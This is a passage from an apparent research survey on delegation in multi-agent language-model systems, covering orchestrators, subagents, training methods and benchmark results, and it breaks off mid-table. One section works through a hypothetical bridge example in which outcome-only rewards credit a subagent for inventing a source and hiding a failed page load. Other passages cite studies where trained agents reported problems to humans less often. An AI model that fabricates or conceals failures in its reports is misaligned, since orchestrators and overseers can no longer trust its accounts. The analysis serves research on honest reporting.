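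The researchers also ran three of the models in their makers' own coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, where the agent that writes the code can read the contract file itself. All of those builds were able to read their attachments. Overall scores are harder to interpret, because these coding agents have different tools and no comparable limits on tokens. The main score takes the lowest result from three separate builds on each test case, then averages those results across the test cases. With instructions to test and improve its program, Opus 5 scored 59.1% in Claude Code and 44.7% in the researchers' setup. Without those instructions, it scored 51.7% in Claude Code and 55.7% in the researchers' setup, which was ahead only because of one task, checking invoices. At least for a strong model, isolating the coding subagent did not greatly reduce performance.

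AppSci-Bench does not test Yan's point about implicit decisions, because its setup has no second coding subagent whose choices could conflict with the first's.

### One writer and several contributors

Ten months after his first post, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition had found multi-agent designs that worked. He still objected to multiple agents writing code in parallel. He now recommended that several agents contribute ideas while only one writes. The writer may still make bad implicit decisions, but no other agent is making conflicting ones at the same time. Yan's evidence comes from company figures and experience with Cognition's own products, and he published no method for either.

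In one of these designs, Devin writes a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) and a separate agent, Devin Review, checks it for bugs. According to Yan, Devin Review finds an average of 2 bugs per pull request, and about 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors, missed edge cases and security vulnerabilities. The two agents sometimes go through several rounds so that Devin can fix most bugs before a person opens the pull request.

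Cognition found that the reviewer worked best when it shared no context with the coder beforehand, which seems to conflict with the 2025 advice to share everything. Yan offers two explanations. A reviewer without the specification has to work out what the code does by reading it, and it may question something the coder accepted, such as a user's request for an insecure design. Its context is also much shorter than that of a coder that has been working for hours, so it suffers less from context rot. Because the reviewer doesn't know what the user asked for, the coder has to compare the reviewer's findings with the user's instructions and reject any findings that don't apply. Otherwise, the two agents can get stuck in a loop or do work that nobody wanted.

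Yan's figures show that the reviewer finds bugs, but they don't show that its clean context is the reason, because he gives no results for a reviewer that had read the coder's history. He also leaves out the number of pull requests and the false-alarm rate. If the two agents run on the same model, they share blind spots from training, which a clean context would not remove. Yan concedes that such biases may exist but assumes that training is now good enough for them not to matter much.

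Cognition came to the opposite conclusion about sharing context when one agent asks another for advice. In what Yan calls a "smart friend" arrangement, a cheaper model does the work and can consult a stronger one. Cognition gives the stronger model a copy of the full context, because the cheaper model may leave out the information that would explain the problem if it chooses what to share. Cognition also had better results when the cheaper model asked broad questions such as "what should I do?", because it often can't tell which narrow question to ask.

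Even a full copy of the cheaper model's context contains only what that model has looked at. If it never opened the relevant file, the adviser tends to invent a theory when it should tell the cheaper model to read the file and ask again. Yan says the first version, in which Cognition's own model SWE-1.5 consulted Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not really work because SWE-1.5 was poor at judging when and what to ask. He reports better results when Claude and GPT models consulted each other, but gives no numbers.

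Cognition has since put the stronger model in charge with a design called Devin Fusion, in which a frontier model plans and reviews while a cheaper one carries out the work. In September 2026, Cognition reported that Fusion scored 63.2 on a coding benchmark at $1.43 per task, compared with 63.6 at $2.68 for Claude Fable 5.1. The stronger model now decides what to hand over, which avoids SWE-1.5's problem, but the cheaper model may again depend on a brief. ZenML's *Multi-Model Routing for Cost-Efficient AI Code Generation* describes both agents as able to gather context for themselves, so the cheaper one can look up some of what a brief leaves out.

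### Managers that assume too much

Devin can also orchestrate other Devins. According to Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026), each subagent starts with a clean context in its own virtual machine and can test its changes before it reports back. Cognition suggests jobs such as checking every page of an application, replacing one icon library with another, and auditing software packages ten at a time. Several agents may write code at once, so the single-writer rule holds only within each part of a job, and the orchestrator has to resolve any conflicts between parts. The orchestrator can also message subagents while they work and read their full trajectories, so it can override the default isolation.

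Yan says these orchestrators gave overly detailed orders even when they had little context on the code base, and acted as if their subagents shared their state when they did not. This would explain a brief like the one in the policy-checking example, since an orchestrator with the field name in its own context could leave it out as if the subagent had it too. Subagents, in turn, did not by default send the orchestrator messages that it could pass on to the rest of the team. Yan attributes this to models not having been trained in settings that required it. Cognition had to work on each problem specifically and was still improving on all of them in April.

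According to the Latent Space episode, Cognition gave Devins a tool for messaging any other Devin. The result was "a really chaotic world", and the most practical arrangement was still one Devin that divides the work among relatively isolated ones.

### Choosing between isolation and sharing

Floyd's idea of coupling fits Cognition's cases better than the distinction between reading and writing, though that distinction is a useful first guide. Replacing an icon library involves a lot of writing, but once someone has decided which new icon replaces each old one, the agents can work on separate folders without affecting one another. Two subagents that only read can still make conflicting decisions. If each collects one company's revenue, and one counts a subsidiary that the other would have left out, the orchestrator will compare figures calculated in different ways.

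Isolation therefore suits questions with a definite answer and independent batches of work. It is safer if tests can show whether the parts fit together. Yan says that some well-known demonstrations, in which large numbers of agents built a web browser or a compiler, had a simple criterion of success that software could check, which most real software lacks. In review, ignorance of the earlier reasoning may itself be useful, provided that someone with the full context judges the findings.

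Sharing the full history is worthwhile when the parts have to match in ways nobody has written down, or when the requirements emerged over a long conversation. It also helps an adviser looking for the cause of a problem, since nobody knows yet which details matter. If the parts are still being made, though, a copy of the history isn't enough, and it is safer to have one agent make them in turn. The developer can put exact details such as `file_data` in a file that every subagent reads. Those details then require neither a shared history nor a single agent, and they don't depend on the orchestrator including them in a brief.

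## Models trained to delegate and keep only the result

Anthropic wrote rules about the number of subagents into Claude's prompts, and Cognition had to work around orchestrators that treated subagents as if they had the orchestrator's full context. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that such rules and workarounds would not last, because models would learn through training when to split a task and how many subagents to start. Several research groups have since trained models to do parts of this. Others leave the model unchanged and rebuild the harness, the program that runs the agent loop and decides what enters each context. Some papers do both, so a headline score may not show whether the gain came from training, context isolation or more searching.

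### Context-Folding

*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) changes both the harness and the model, and measures the two changes separately. The agent has two extra tools, `branch` and `return`. `branch` takes a description and a detailed prompt and opens a side context for one subtask. `return` takes a message and closes the branch. The harness then removes the branch's steps from the context and keeps only the message. The main thread acts as the orchestrator and the branch as a subagent, although one model writes both.

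The isolation works in only one direction. A branch starts with the main thread's history in its context, so it doesn't depend on the kind of thin brief Yan criticised. Branches run one at a time and cannot open branches of their own.

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task several times and training makes the steps of its better attempts more likely. Their version, FoldGRPO, uses eight attempts per question. An attempt earns R = 1 for a correct result and R = 0 otherwise. Each token the model wrote then gets an "advantage", which sets how strongly training encourages it or, if negative, discourages it:

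A = (clip(R + Q, 0, 1) − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

The mean and standard deviation cover all eight attempts, and the clip function keeps R + Q between 0 and 1. Q is a process reward, which here can only be zero or negative:

- Q = −1 for tokens in the main thread once it fills more than half of the context limit, except in turns that open a branch.
- Q = −0.2 for all tokens in a branch that went beyond its subtask. A small model, GPT-5-nano, judges this from the branch's prompt and its return.
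- Q = −1 for tokens in a turn whose tool call failed.

In a failed attempt, R is already 0, so the clipping cancels the penalties. They matter only in successful attempts, where they take credit away from particular steps. None of them depends on whether the return is true. The penalty for leaving the subtask could even discourage the model from reporting a detour, because the judge doesn't see the steps themselves and would probably miss a detour that the return didn't mention.

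The main test was 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. All agents in the table use the same model.

| Agent | Context limit | Score before training | After ordinary reinforcement learning | After FoldGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 32,000 tokens | 28.6% | 44.6% | |
| Single agent | 327,000 tokens | 47.8% | 54.0% | |
| Agent that summarises its history | 32,000 tokens, up to 10 times | 38.6% | 52.7% | |
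| Folding agent | 32,000 tokens, up to 10 branches | 42.0% | 56.7% | 62.0% |

Before training, folding worked well within a small context window but scored 5.8 points lower than keeping everything in a large one. Ordinary reinforcement learning put it 2.7 points ahead of the large window, a difference of four questions. The process penalties added another 5.3 points. Most of the gain therefore came from training, and isolation helped mainly after the model had learned to use it.

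Some of the improvement also came from making more tool calls. The fully trained folding agent made 19.2 per question, compared with 10.2 for the trained single agent with the large window. But the trained summarising agent made 18.0 and scored only 52.7%, so the extra calls can't explain the whole improvement. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repairs, folding saved context without solving noticeably more tasks. The folding agent scored 58.0% with 96.5 calls, and the single agent scored 57.4% with 55.4.

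The penalties kept the context short. After FoldGRPO training, the main thread on BrowseComp-Plus averaged 7,752 tokens, while the agent processed more than 100,000 in total. Ordinary reinforcement learning lengthened the main thread from 12,195 tokens to 22,285. The agent also continued to branch on larger tasks. When Sun and colleagues combined 50 easy questions into one, it opened 32.6 branches on average, although it had never used more than ten in training.

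### Recursive Language Models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) obtained most of the results in *Recursive Language Models* without any training. Their harness stores a long input as a variable in a Python session. The orchestrator at first receives only facts about the variable, such as its length and opening words. It writes code to search the text or split it into pieces, and that code can call a language model on each piece and store the answers in other variables. The harness adds only a shortened version of the printed output to the orchestrator's context. When the code sets a variable called `Final`, the harness returns its value as the answer.

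In ordinary delegation, every result a subagent returns enters the orchestrator's context. Here, a loop can make a thousand calls and count or combine the answers without the orchestrator reading any of them. One wrong answer among the thousand would probably go unnoticed, but the answers stay in the session, so later code can still check them.

Zhang and colleagues varied the "recursion depth", which helps separate two effects. At depth 0, the orchestrator can write code but cannot call other models. At depth 1, it can call a model that only answers. At greater depths, the called model gets a Python session and can make its own calls. The results below use GPT-5 as the orchestrator and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls.

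| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, 6 to 11 million tokens | CodeQA, 23,000 to 4.2 million | OOLONG, 131,000 | OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 | 24.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated compaction | 70.5 | 58.0 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 88.0 | 58.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Depth 1 | 91.3 | 62.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Depth 3 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, where the answer depends on a few of 1,000 documents, keeping the input out of the context produced nearly all the gain. Calls to a second model added 3.3 points and raised the average cost from $0.44 to $0.99. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 when the researchers gave it the documents as a file.

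Calls mattered much more on OOLONG, whose answers depend on almost every line of the input, and on OOLONG-Pairs, which requires comparing almost every pair of entries. Code can find a keyword cheaply, but a model has to read a line to classify its meaning. (The compaction baseline was somewhat weak, because a very small model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the summaries.)

Zhang and colleagues compare costs instead of total tokens. They estimate that reading one BrowseComp-Plus input with GPT-5-mini would cost $1.50 to $2.75. At depth 1, the recursive system cost less than that, so it must have skipped much of the text. Its advantage there came from choosing what to read.

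The same harness gave mixed results with Qwen3-Coder. The model's CodeQA score was 66.0 without calls and 56.0 with them, and its OOLONG score fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses at greater depths to Qwen3-Coder's frequent syntax errors, which spread through the recursive calls. With GPT-5.2, a stronger model, the harness raised the overall score on a test of long reasoning from 38.7 to 50.6 but lowered the mathematics score from 26.0 to 5.6. Hints about how to divide the problems raised the mathematics score to 32.0.

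The researchers trained only small models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 selected trajectories from the much larger Qwen3-Coder, which improved Qwen3-8B's scores in the harness by a median of 28.3% and made it more than three times as fast. They focused on teaching the orchestrator to handle the Python session and start calls, because they assumed a good general model already knows how to answer them. The method therefore doesn't separately train the model to admit that a call found nothing.

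### AOrchestra

Where the recursive harness lets the orchestrator examine the input through code, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, take away all direct access to the task. The orchestrator cannot search, open files or run commands. At each step it can only delegate or finish, and each delegation specifies a subagent by four items:

- **Instruction:** the subtask and what counts as success.
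- **Context:** the parts of the earlier work that the subagent should know.
- **Tools:** the actions available to the subagent.
- **Model:** the language model that runs it.

A subagent can take up to 50 steps, and the orchestrator can make up to ten attempts. The subagent returns a summary of the result, any relevant files or references, and error messages or logs if it failed. A reviewing model also reads the subagent's trajectory and summarises the main points, so the orchestrator presumably doesn't have to rely on the subagent's account alone. The published ablations don't measure how much this reviewer helps.

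Ruan and colleagues first tested the harness without training, using Gemini 3 Flash for the orchestrator and subagents. It scored 80.0% on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, compared with 66.1% for the best other harness with the same model. It scored 52.9% against 34.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and 82.0% against 64.0% on a sample of 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified. These comparisons come from the paper's results table because the paper gives several inconsistent figures for its overall gain. But with DeepSeek-V3.2 subagents, the harness scored 76.0% on the SWE-Bench sample, while the simpler mini-SWE-agent scored 84.0% with that model.

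Extra computation probably explains part of the improvement. On GAIA, AOrchestra cost $0.79 per task with Gemini 3 Flash, about eleven times the $0.07 of a single agent with the same model. However, higher spending does not always produce a better score. With DeepSeek subagents, AOrchestra reached 67.9% for $0.14, while a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent scored 53.9% for $0.19. The comparisons are in dollars rather than total tokens, and they omit the length of the orchestrator's context.

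One ablation is relevant to Yan's advice to share full trajectories. On 50 GAIA questions, the researchers gave subagents no context, the orchestrator's full context, or context selected by the orchestrator. The reported averages are 86%, 84% and 96%, respectively, but the scores by difficulty level fit 42, 42 and 46 correct answers, or 84%, 84% and 92%. Selected context did best in both sets of figures, though its lead may have been only four questions.

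The team then trained a small orchestrator, Qwen3-8B, to imitate 2,000 trajectories from Gemini 3 Flash. Its GAIA score rose from 57.0% to 68.5%, while the subagents stayed the same. It made 56% more attempts after training, and the cost per task rose from $0.36 to $0.68, so it had learned to keep trying as well as to delegate. In a setup with several subagent models, rewriting the orchestrator's prompt after trial runs raised the score from 72.1% to 75.2% and lowered the cost from $0.70 to $0.57, without changing any model.

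### Kimi's agent swarm

The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, used reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator. Its subagents are "frozen", meaning that they run on earlier versions of the model that training does not change. The orchestrator learns from the results they return as it would from search results. Moonshot chose this design because whether the final answer is right or wrong does not show which subagents worked correctly.

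The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last part, r_perf, scores the final result. The r_parallel term rewards starting subagents, because an untrained orchestrator tends to do everything itself. This reward alone would encourage it to start many pointless subagents, so r_finish rewards completed subtasks. The weights on these two terms, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, leaving only r_perf.

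Moonshot also limits the number of "critical steps", which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group. If three subagents take 5, 8 and 20 steps, the group adds 20. Starting more subagents reduces the total only if it shortens the slowest subagent's work.

On broad searches, the swarm raised the F1 score, which combines completeness and precision, from 72.8% to 79.0% compared with a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast. These figures don't separate the effect of isolation from the effect of searching more. Parallel work doesn't help with every kind of question. When Sun and colleagues trained a parallel version of their folding agent, it read 110 pages per question instead of 80 but scored 61.3%, about the same as the non-parallel version.

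An outside test, *SwarmBench* (2026), found that Kimi K2.5 kept more subagents running at once than any other orchestrator tested, but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that Moonshot raised the limit from 100 subagents in K2.5 to 300 in K2.6, but has not published the full training algorithm, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

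### How a false return can earn credit

Freezing the subagents during training avoids having to divide credit between them and the orchestrator, but they then learn nothing about honest reporting. Training them too, but rewarding only the final answer, can teach them the wrong lesson about it.

Suppose the question is whether the Harl Street Bridge or the Mill Lane Bridge opened first. The true years are 1911 and 1923. The orchestrator sends a subagent to research each bridge and makes four attempts at the whole task. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each successful attempt has an advantage of +1 and each failed one −1. If the subagents inherit that advantage, the Harl Street subagent gets the following credit:

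| Attempt | Return from the Harl Street subagent | Final answer | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "1915 (town archive)", though the archive never loaded | Harl Street, correct | +1 |
| 2 | "1911 (town archive)", which is true | Mill Lane, wrong because the other subagent reported 1901 | −1 |
| 3 | "The archive did not load. I found no date." | Mill Lane, a wrong guess | −1 |
| 4 | "1911 (town archive)", which is true | Harl Street, correct | +1 |

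Training would encourage the invented source in attempt 1 and discourage the honest admission in attempt 3. FoldGRPO would have the same problem. In attempt 1, it would penalise the turn in which the page failed to load but still give +1 to the return that hid the failure.

Over many attempts, a reward for the final answer can still teach a subagent to report failures honestly if the orchestrator responds well to those reports. Suppose that when the subagent can't find a year and invents one, the final answer is correct 60% of the time. If the orchestrator responds to an admitted failure by trying another source and is then right 80% of the time, admitting the failure earns more reward on average. If the orchestrator guesses instead and is right 50% of the time, inventing a year earns more.

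### Rewards for the return itself

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, train the orchestrator and subagents together but judge each return separately. A judge model receives the question, the correct answer, the brief, the return and up to 8,000 characters of what the subagent's tools found, then labels the return helpful, neutral or harmful. The label adds no reward and only limits how the team's advantage applies to that return. A helpful return cannot receive a negative advantage, a harmful one cannot receive a positive advantage, and a neutral one receives the team's advantage unchanged.

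In the bridge example, this raises the credit for the true return in attempt 2 from −1 to 0. The effect on attempt 1 is less certain. The judge's instructions list fabricated evidence as harmful, but they define harm as pushing the search towards a wrong answer, and the false year supported the right one. The false return's credit falls from +1 to 0 if the judge chooses "harmful" and stays at +1 if it chooses "neutral". The instructions explicitly classify a cautious failed search as neutral, so the honest admission in attempt 3 keeps its −1, still the lowest credit of the four.

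Wu and colleagues compared four versions of the model Ling-3-Flash on BrowseComp. All four first learned from example trajectories, and three were then trained further with reinforcement learning.

| Reinforcement learning | Accuracy | Helpful returns | Harmful returns | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Orchestrator only, frozen subagents | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
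| Both, with shared credit | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
| Both, with each return judged | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

Sharing the team's credit made the returns worse, as the bridge example would suggest. Judging the returns separately reduced the harmful ones, though about one in ten was still misleading. Accuracy was only one point higher than in the version without reinforcement learning. The larger benefit was a 39.5% cut in critical steps. The judge's labels also guided the training, so some of the improvement in those labels may come from learning what this particular judge rates highly.

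Wu and colleagues also tested whether delegation itself helped. The original Ling-3-Flash scored 59.0% without subagents and 58.0% with them. After the full training, it scored 66.5% without them and 73.5% with them, while its token use with subagents rose by only about 2%. This agrees with the folding results, in which the model had to learn to delegate before delegation helped. A more capable model may not need this training, since DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 7.9 points from the same harness without it.

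Rewarding honest reporting more directly requires something that software or a judge can check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that training based only on behaviour cannot directly reward a model for saying what it believes. But if a reliable check rewards true answers, the model does best by giving the answer it considers most likely. This does not settle how to reward a report such as "I found no date", which is true but incomplete.

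*Loyal Agents* (2026), which deals with agents acting for a client rather than with subagents, scores the decision and its evidence separately:

R = −1 + (2 − η)D + ηF

D is 1 for the right decision and 0 for a wrong one, F is the share of support a judge finds for the stated reasons, and η is normally 0.5. For the bridge, D could stand for the correct year and F for support in the subagent's trajectory. A documented "1911" would earn 1, an honest failure −0.5 and the invented "1915" −1, which is a sensible order. But a lucky guess of "1911" would earn 0.5, so a subagent that guesses right more than a third of the time would do better by guessing than by admitting failure. Raising η to 1 would remove that incentive, because a lucky guess and an honest failure would then both earn 0. The trainer would also need the right answer to every subtask, but many datasets contain only the answer to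 the whole question.

Another possibility is to train a separate model to find the errors a return leaves out. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) rewards a model for marking the wrong steps in a trajectory and leaving the correct ones unmarked. On a failed trajectory, the step score is the product of the model's performance on these two tasks, so approving every step scores zero. Such a model could do the job of AOrchestra's reviewer, but only with access to the trace.

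Training for other goals can also weaken a model's habit of reporting problems. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), agents trained on collective rewards mostly still recognised unsafe situations and refused to take part, but they reported them to humans less often in two of three scenarios. The experiments do not establish why. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) found in coding experiments that directly rewarding failure reports could restore them while the model still produced some, but not after they had disappeared from its sampled attempts. It recommends penalising the model, on incorrect attempts, for drifting too far from the original model, which can preserve honest reporting only if the original model already reports honestly.

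## A web-search experiment in which the orchestrator sees only answers

Several of these models learned to delegate in training, but many developers just give an existing model a tool for calling subagents. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, tested how well this works for factual web search. They asked short questions with answers that are easy to check, and compared orchestrators that see only their subagents' answers with single agents that search for themselves. On average, delegation made little difference for facts from before the models' knowledge cutoffs (the dates their training data end), but it made answers about later facts noticeably worse.

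### Questions, configurations and budgets

The four models, all from 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and the open-weight models GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B. An orchestrator and its subagents always ran on the same model. Each prompt asked about one to five unrelated items, such as the release years of five books.

| Dataset | Older facts | Newer facts | Prompts, older and newer | Items per prompt |
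|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular books | 2014–2019 | 2026 | 120 and 20 | 5 |
| Nobel laureates | 2014–2019 | 2025–2026 | 34 and 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Countries' GDP | 2019 | 2025 | 30 and 30 | 4 |
| Products that won a design award | 2021 | 2026 | 30 and 30 | 4 |

Every prompt ran in four configurations. With no tools, the model answered from memory. As a single agent, it could search the web and open pages. Under forced delegation, an orchestrator without web access had to split the prompt into parts, send each part to a subagent and combine the answers. Optional delegation worked the same way, except that the orchestrator could answer a part from memory instead of delegating it.

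The limits on tool calls depended on the number of items. For five books, the single agent could make 10 searches and 15 page visits, divided freely among the titles. An orchestrator could make 10 subagent calls, each with its own limit of 2 searches and 3 page visits. The delegated system could therefore make twice as many searches and page visits in total, but no subagent could make a third search for a difficult title. To search further, the orchestrator had to send the title to a new subagent, which would start over.

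### Accuracy before and after the cutoff

Without tools, all four models scored 0 on the newer books and Nobel questions and at most 0.06 on the newer GDP questions, so those answers had to come from the web. With tools, the average accuracy was as follows:

| Configuration | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |

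Most of the decline on newer facts came with delegation. The single agent in this experiment lost just two points, so the newer facts can't have been much harder to find. Some decline would not be surprising even without delegation, because a model that has part of an answer in memory only has to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which tested 11 models as search agents, found lower scores on questions designed to keep them from relying on memory.

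Four models, four datasets and two periods make 32 combinations, and Stojanovska and colleagues report that delegation did worse than the single agent in most cases. On books, GDP and Nobel laureates, which account for 24 of the combinations, forced delegation lowered accuracy in 15, raised it in 8 and left it unchanged in 1. Optional delegation lowered it in 17, raised it in 4 and left it unchanged in 3. The largest differences were very uneven:

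| Model and questions | Single agent | Forced delegation | Optional delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GDP in 2019 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5, GDP in 2025 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5, newer books | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| GPT-OSS, GDP in 2019 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS, newer books | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Claude, older products | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Qwen, older Nobel questions | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

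GPT-5 was the strongest single agent and had the worst losses. Its accuracy on 2025 GDP fell by 54 points under forced delegation, although it answered the same kind of question about 2019 almost perfectly. If every combination counts equally, GPT-5's losses on newer GDP figures and newer books lower the forced-delegation average for newer facts by about 5 points. That is more than half of the 9-point gap between forced delegation and the single agent, so the averages are weaker evidence about delegation in general than they seem.

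Many of the other differences are small enough to be chance. The 95% confidence intervals for the single agent and forced delegation overlap in all but five of the same 24 combinations. In those five, forced delegation scored lower with GPT-5 and GPT-OSS on the newer book questions, GPT-5 on the newer GDP questions and GPT-OSS on the older GDP questions, and higher with Qwen on the older Nobel questions. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real effect, but the newer Nobel set has only 24 items, so a few answers can change its scores a lot.

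Unlike the other models, Qwen mostly gained from forced delegation, which improved its accuracy in six of eight conditions, by as much as 25 points on the newer products. As a single agent, Qwen gained little from its tools on some older facts. It scored 0.30 on GDP in 2019, compared with 0.23 from memory, and its Nobel score was slightly lower with tools than without. It also made fewer tool calls than the other models. Having to send each item to a separate subagent may have made Qwen work on items it would otherwise have answered carelessly, though the experiment doesn't test this. Claude also gained from forced delegation on older facts, by about 5 points on average, but lost about as much on newer ones.

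The losses still occurred when orchestrators could choose when to delegate. They answered 21% of items from memory, sometimes wrongly. For example, GPT-OSS gave 2021 as the release year of *The Room on Rue Amélie* and named the wrong author. When it had to delegate, it gave the correct year, 2018.

### Briefs that changed the question

The prompts about books evidently gave only titles, since the researchers count the word "book" in a brief as added information. The orchestrator had to guess what kind of work each title referred to or leave the question open. It usually had some idea of what an older book was, but it could easily mistake a book published after its cutoff for something else with the same name.

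*The Night We Met* is a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, but GPT-5 asked its subagent for the release year of Lord Huron's song with the same title. The subagent returned 2015, which was right for the song but wrong for the user's question. For *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, the orchestrator asked its subagent for the most notable film or short film with that title. Evidence of the novel appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent guessed 1913, and the orchestrator gave that as its final answer.

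In the first case, the subagent did what the orchestrator had asked. In the second, it could have corrected the mistake by reporting that it had found a novel and no film. The orchestrator had the other four titles, from which it might have inferred that the whole list was books, while the subagent had the search results but usually only one title. A single agent has the full list, the results and its own earlier guess in one context, which Stojanovska and colleagues think is why its wrong guesses do less harm.

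GPT-5's wrong guesses were also more common in briefs than in searches. When its briefs specified the type of work under forced delegation, they were right 93% of the time for older books and 6% for newer ones. Under optional delegation, the figure for newer books was 4%. When the single agent's first search for a newer book specified the type of work, it was right 63% of the time. The number of queries that named a type varied between models and settings. The orchestrator's instructions may have contributed to these wrong guesses, because they required each subtask to be "self-contained", which gave the model a reason to fill in details.

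Banning such additions would also remove useful ones. One orchestrator added that Kristen Ashley wrote *Sebring*, which helped the subagent find the right book and its year, 2016. A safer brief would keep the user's wording and mark the author as a guess, so that the subagent could drop it if the evidence suggested a different author.

The briefs in the book examples contained extra, false information, but other experiments have found briefs that left information out. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), which tested agents with specialised roles on business tasks, lists missing information as one of three recurring delegation failures. The other two are failing to delegate at all and delegating at the wrong time or in the wrong order. Srivastava and colleagues counted similar hand-off losses in software tasks.

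### Page errors that stayed with the subagent

Websites often refuse automated visitors with a 403 (forbidden) error. A single agent sees which page failed and can try another, but an orchestrator learns of the failure only if the subagent mentions it.

| | Single agent | Forced delegation | Optional delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page visits that returned a 403 error | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| Accuracy on items with a 403 error | 73% | 54% | 52% |
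| Page visits that returned no readable text | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Accuracy on items with an unreadable page | 60% | 50% | 45% |

The single agent's accuracy after a 403 error was close to its average over all questions, while the delegated systems' accuracy was well below their own averages. This fits Stojanovska and colleagues' suggestion that hidden errors make it harder for the system to recover, though they say only that the loss of visibility "may contribute" to the lower accuracy.

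The comparison can't establish more than that, because the three groups of items differ. Subagents encountered the error more often, and those items may have been harder. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS had many page failures on GDP questions, where GPT-5 did badly under delegation anyway. If many of the affected items were GDP questions, the average would be low even if the errors did little harm. A fairer comparison would use the same items and block the same pages in every configuration.

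The subagent saw the 403 errors and could have tried another page, but it was limited to three visits. The single agent could use visits left over from easy items on harder ones. Some of the lower accuracy may therefore come from the subagent running out of visits rather than from the orchestrator not seeing the errors.

*ArcticSwarm* (2026) provides related evidence from a larger system searching the live web. In a run of GPT-5 on BrowseComp, 12.6% of 9,016 subagent tasks had returned nothing by the time the orchestrator answered. Accuracy was 76.0% on questions where no subagent failed and 47.7% where at least five did. This is also a correlation, since harder questions probably lead the orchestrator to start more subagents, which creates more chances of failure. Most of the 634 outright failures came from outside services, and only 5% came from the agents themselves, such as reaching the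 turn limit.

Page errors are also unlikely to explain most wrong answers in web search generally. *SearchAuditor* (2026) traced the failures of search agents on long tasks and found that only 22.8% occurred because the agent never retrieved the decisive evidence. More often, agents mishandled information they already had, for instance by dropping a good candidate or forgetting one of the question's conditions. The agents made an average of 16.7 more tool calls after the step that decided the failure.

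### Correct answers rejected or requested again

Even a correct answer from a subagent helps only if the orchestrator uses it. A GPT-OSS subagent correctly answered that *A Gathering of Shadows* was published in 2016, but the orchestrator put the date at 2022 and wrote "Subagent is wrong."

Such rejections were rare. Orchestrators expressed doubt about 2.6% of returns on older facts and 3.2% on newer ones, but only 0.3% and 0.2% of the correct returns. Their expressed doubts were therefore usually justified, since at most about one in eight of the answers they challenged on older facts was correct, and an even smaller share on newer facts.

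Requests for a second answer were more common and had much less to do with whether the first answer was right. Orchestrators immediately delegated the same task again after 6.6% of all returns on older facts and 8.6% on newer ones. The rates for correct returns were almost the same, at 6.4% and 8.8%. The orchestrator had no search results or rejected sources to help it judge the answer.

GPT-5 repeated up to 54% of its delegated tasks on GDP in 2019. Its accuracy there was 0.98 under forced delegation, so the repetition wasted calls but did little harm to the answers. Asking a second subagent can also be sensible when the first returns an answer without evidence. But two subagents given the same misleading brief may make the same mistake, and their agreement would then look like confirmation.

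Subagents also wasted some calls. Stojanovska and colleagues compared 5,577 pairs of consecutive searches for the same item and judged 9% to be the same search in different words, such as "Turkey real GDP growth 2025" followed by "2025 real GDP growth Turkey". The rate was 7% for single agents and 11% with delegation, mostly because GPT-5's rose from 8% to 19%. For a subagent that may search only twice, one repeat uses half its searches.

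Orchestrators also sometimes put several items into one brief. GPT-OSS did this in 4.5% of its calls under optional delegation. One subagent received a list of at least five book titles and had only the usual two searches to cover them all.

### Asking subagents to report failures

The researchers tried to address two of these problems with a prompt telling agents not to repeat equivalent searches, which they tested on books with two models. Neither model searched less, and although Qwen's share of repeated searches fell from 19.4% to 17.7%, GPT-5's rose from 4.4% to 6.6%.

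The other instruction was meant to reveal the hidden page errors, and told subagents to report the address of any page they could not open. The test used the GDP questions for 2025, where page failures were common.

| Model and configuration | Original instructions | With failure reports | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
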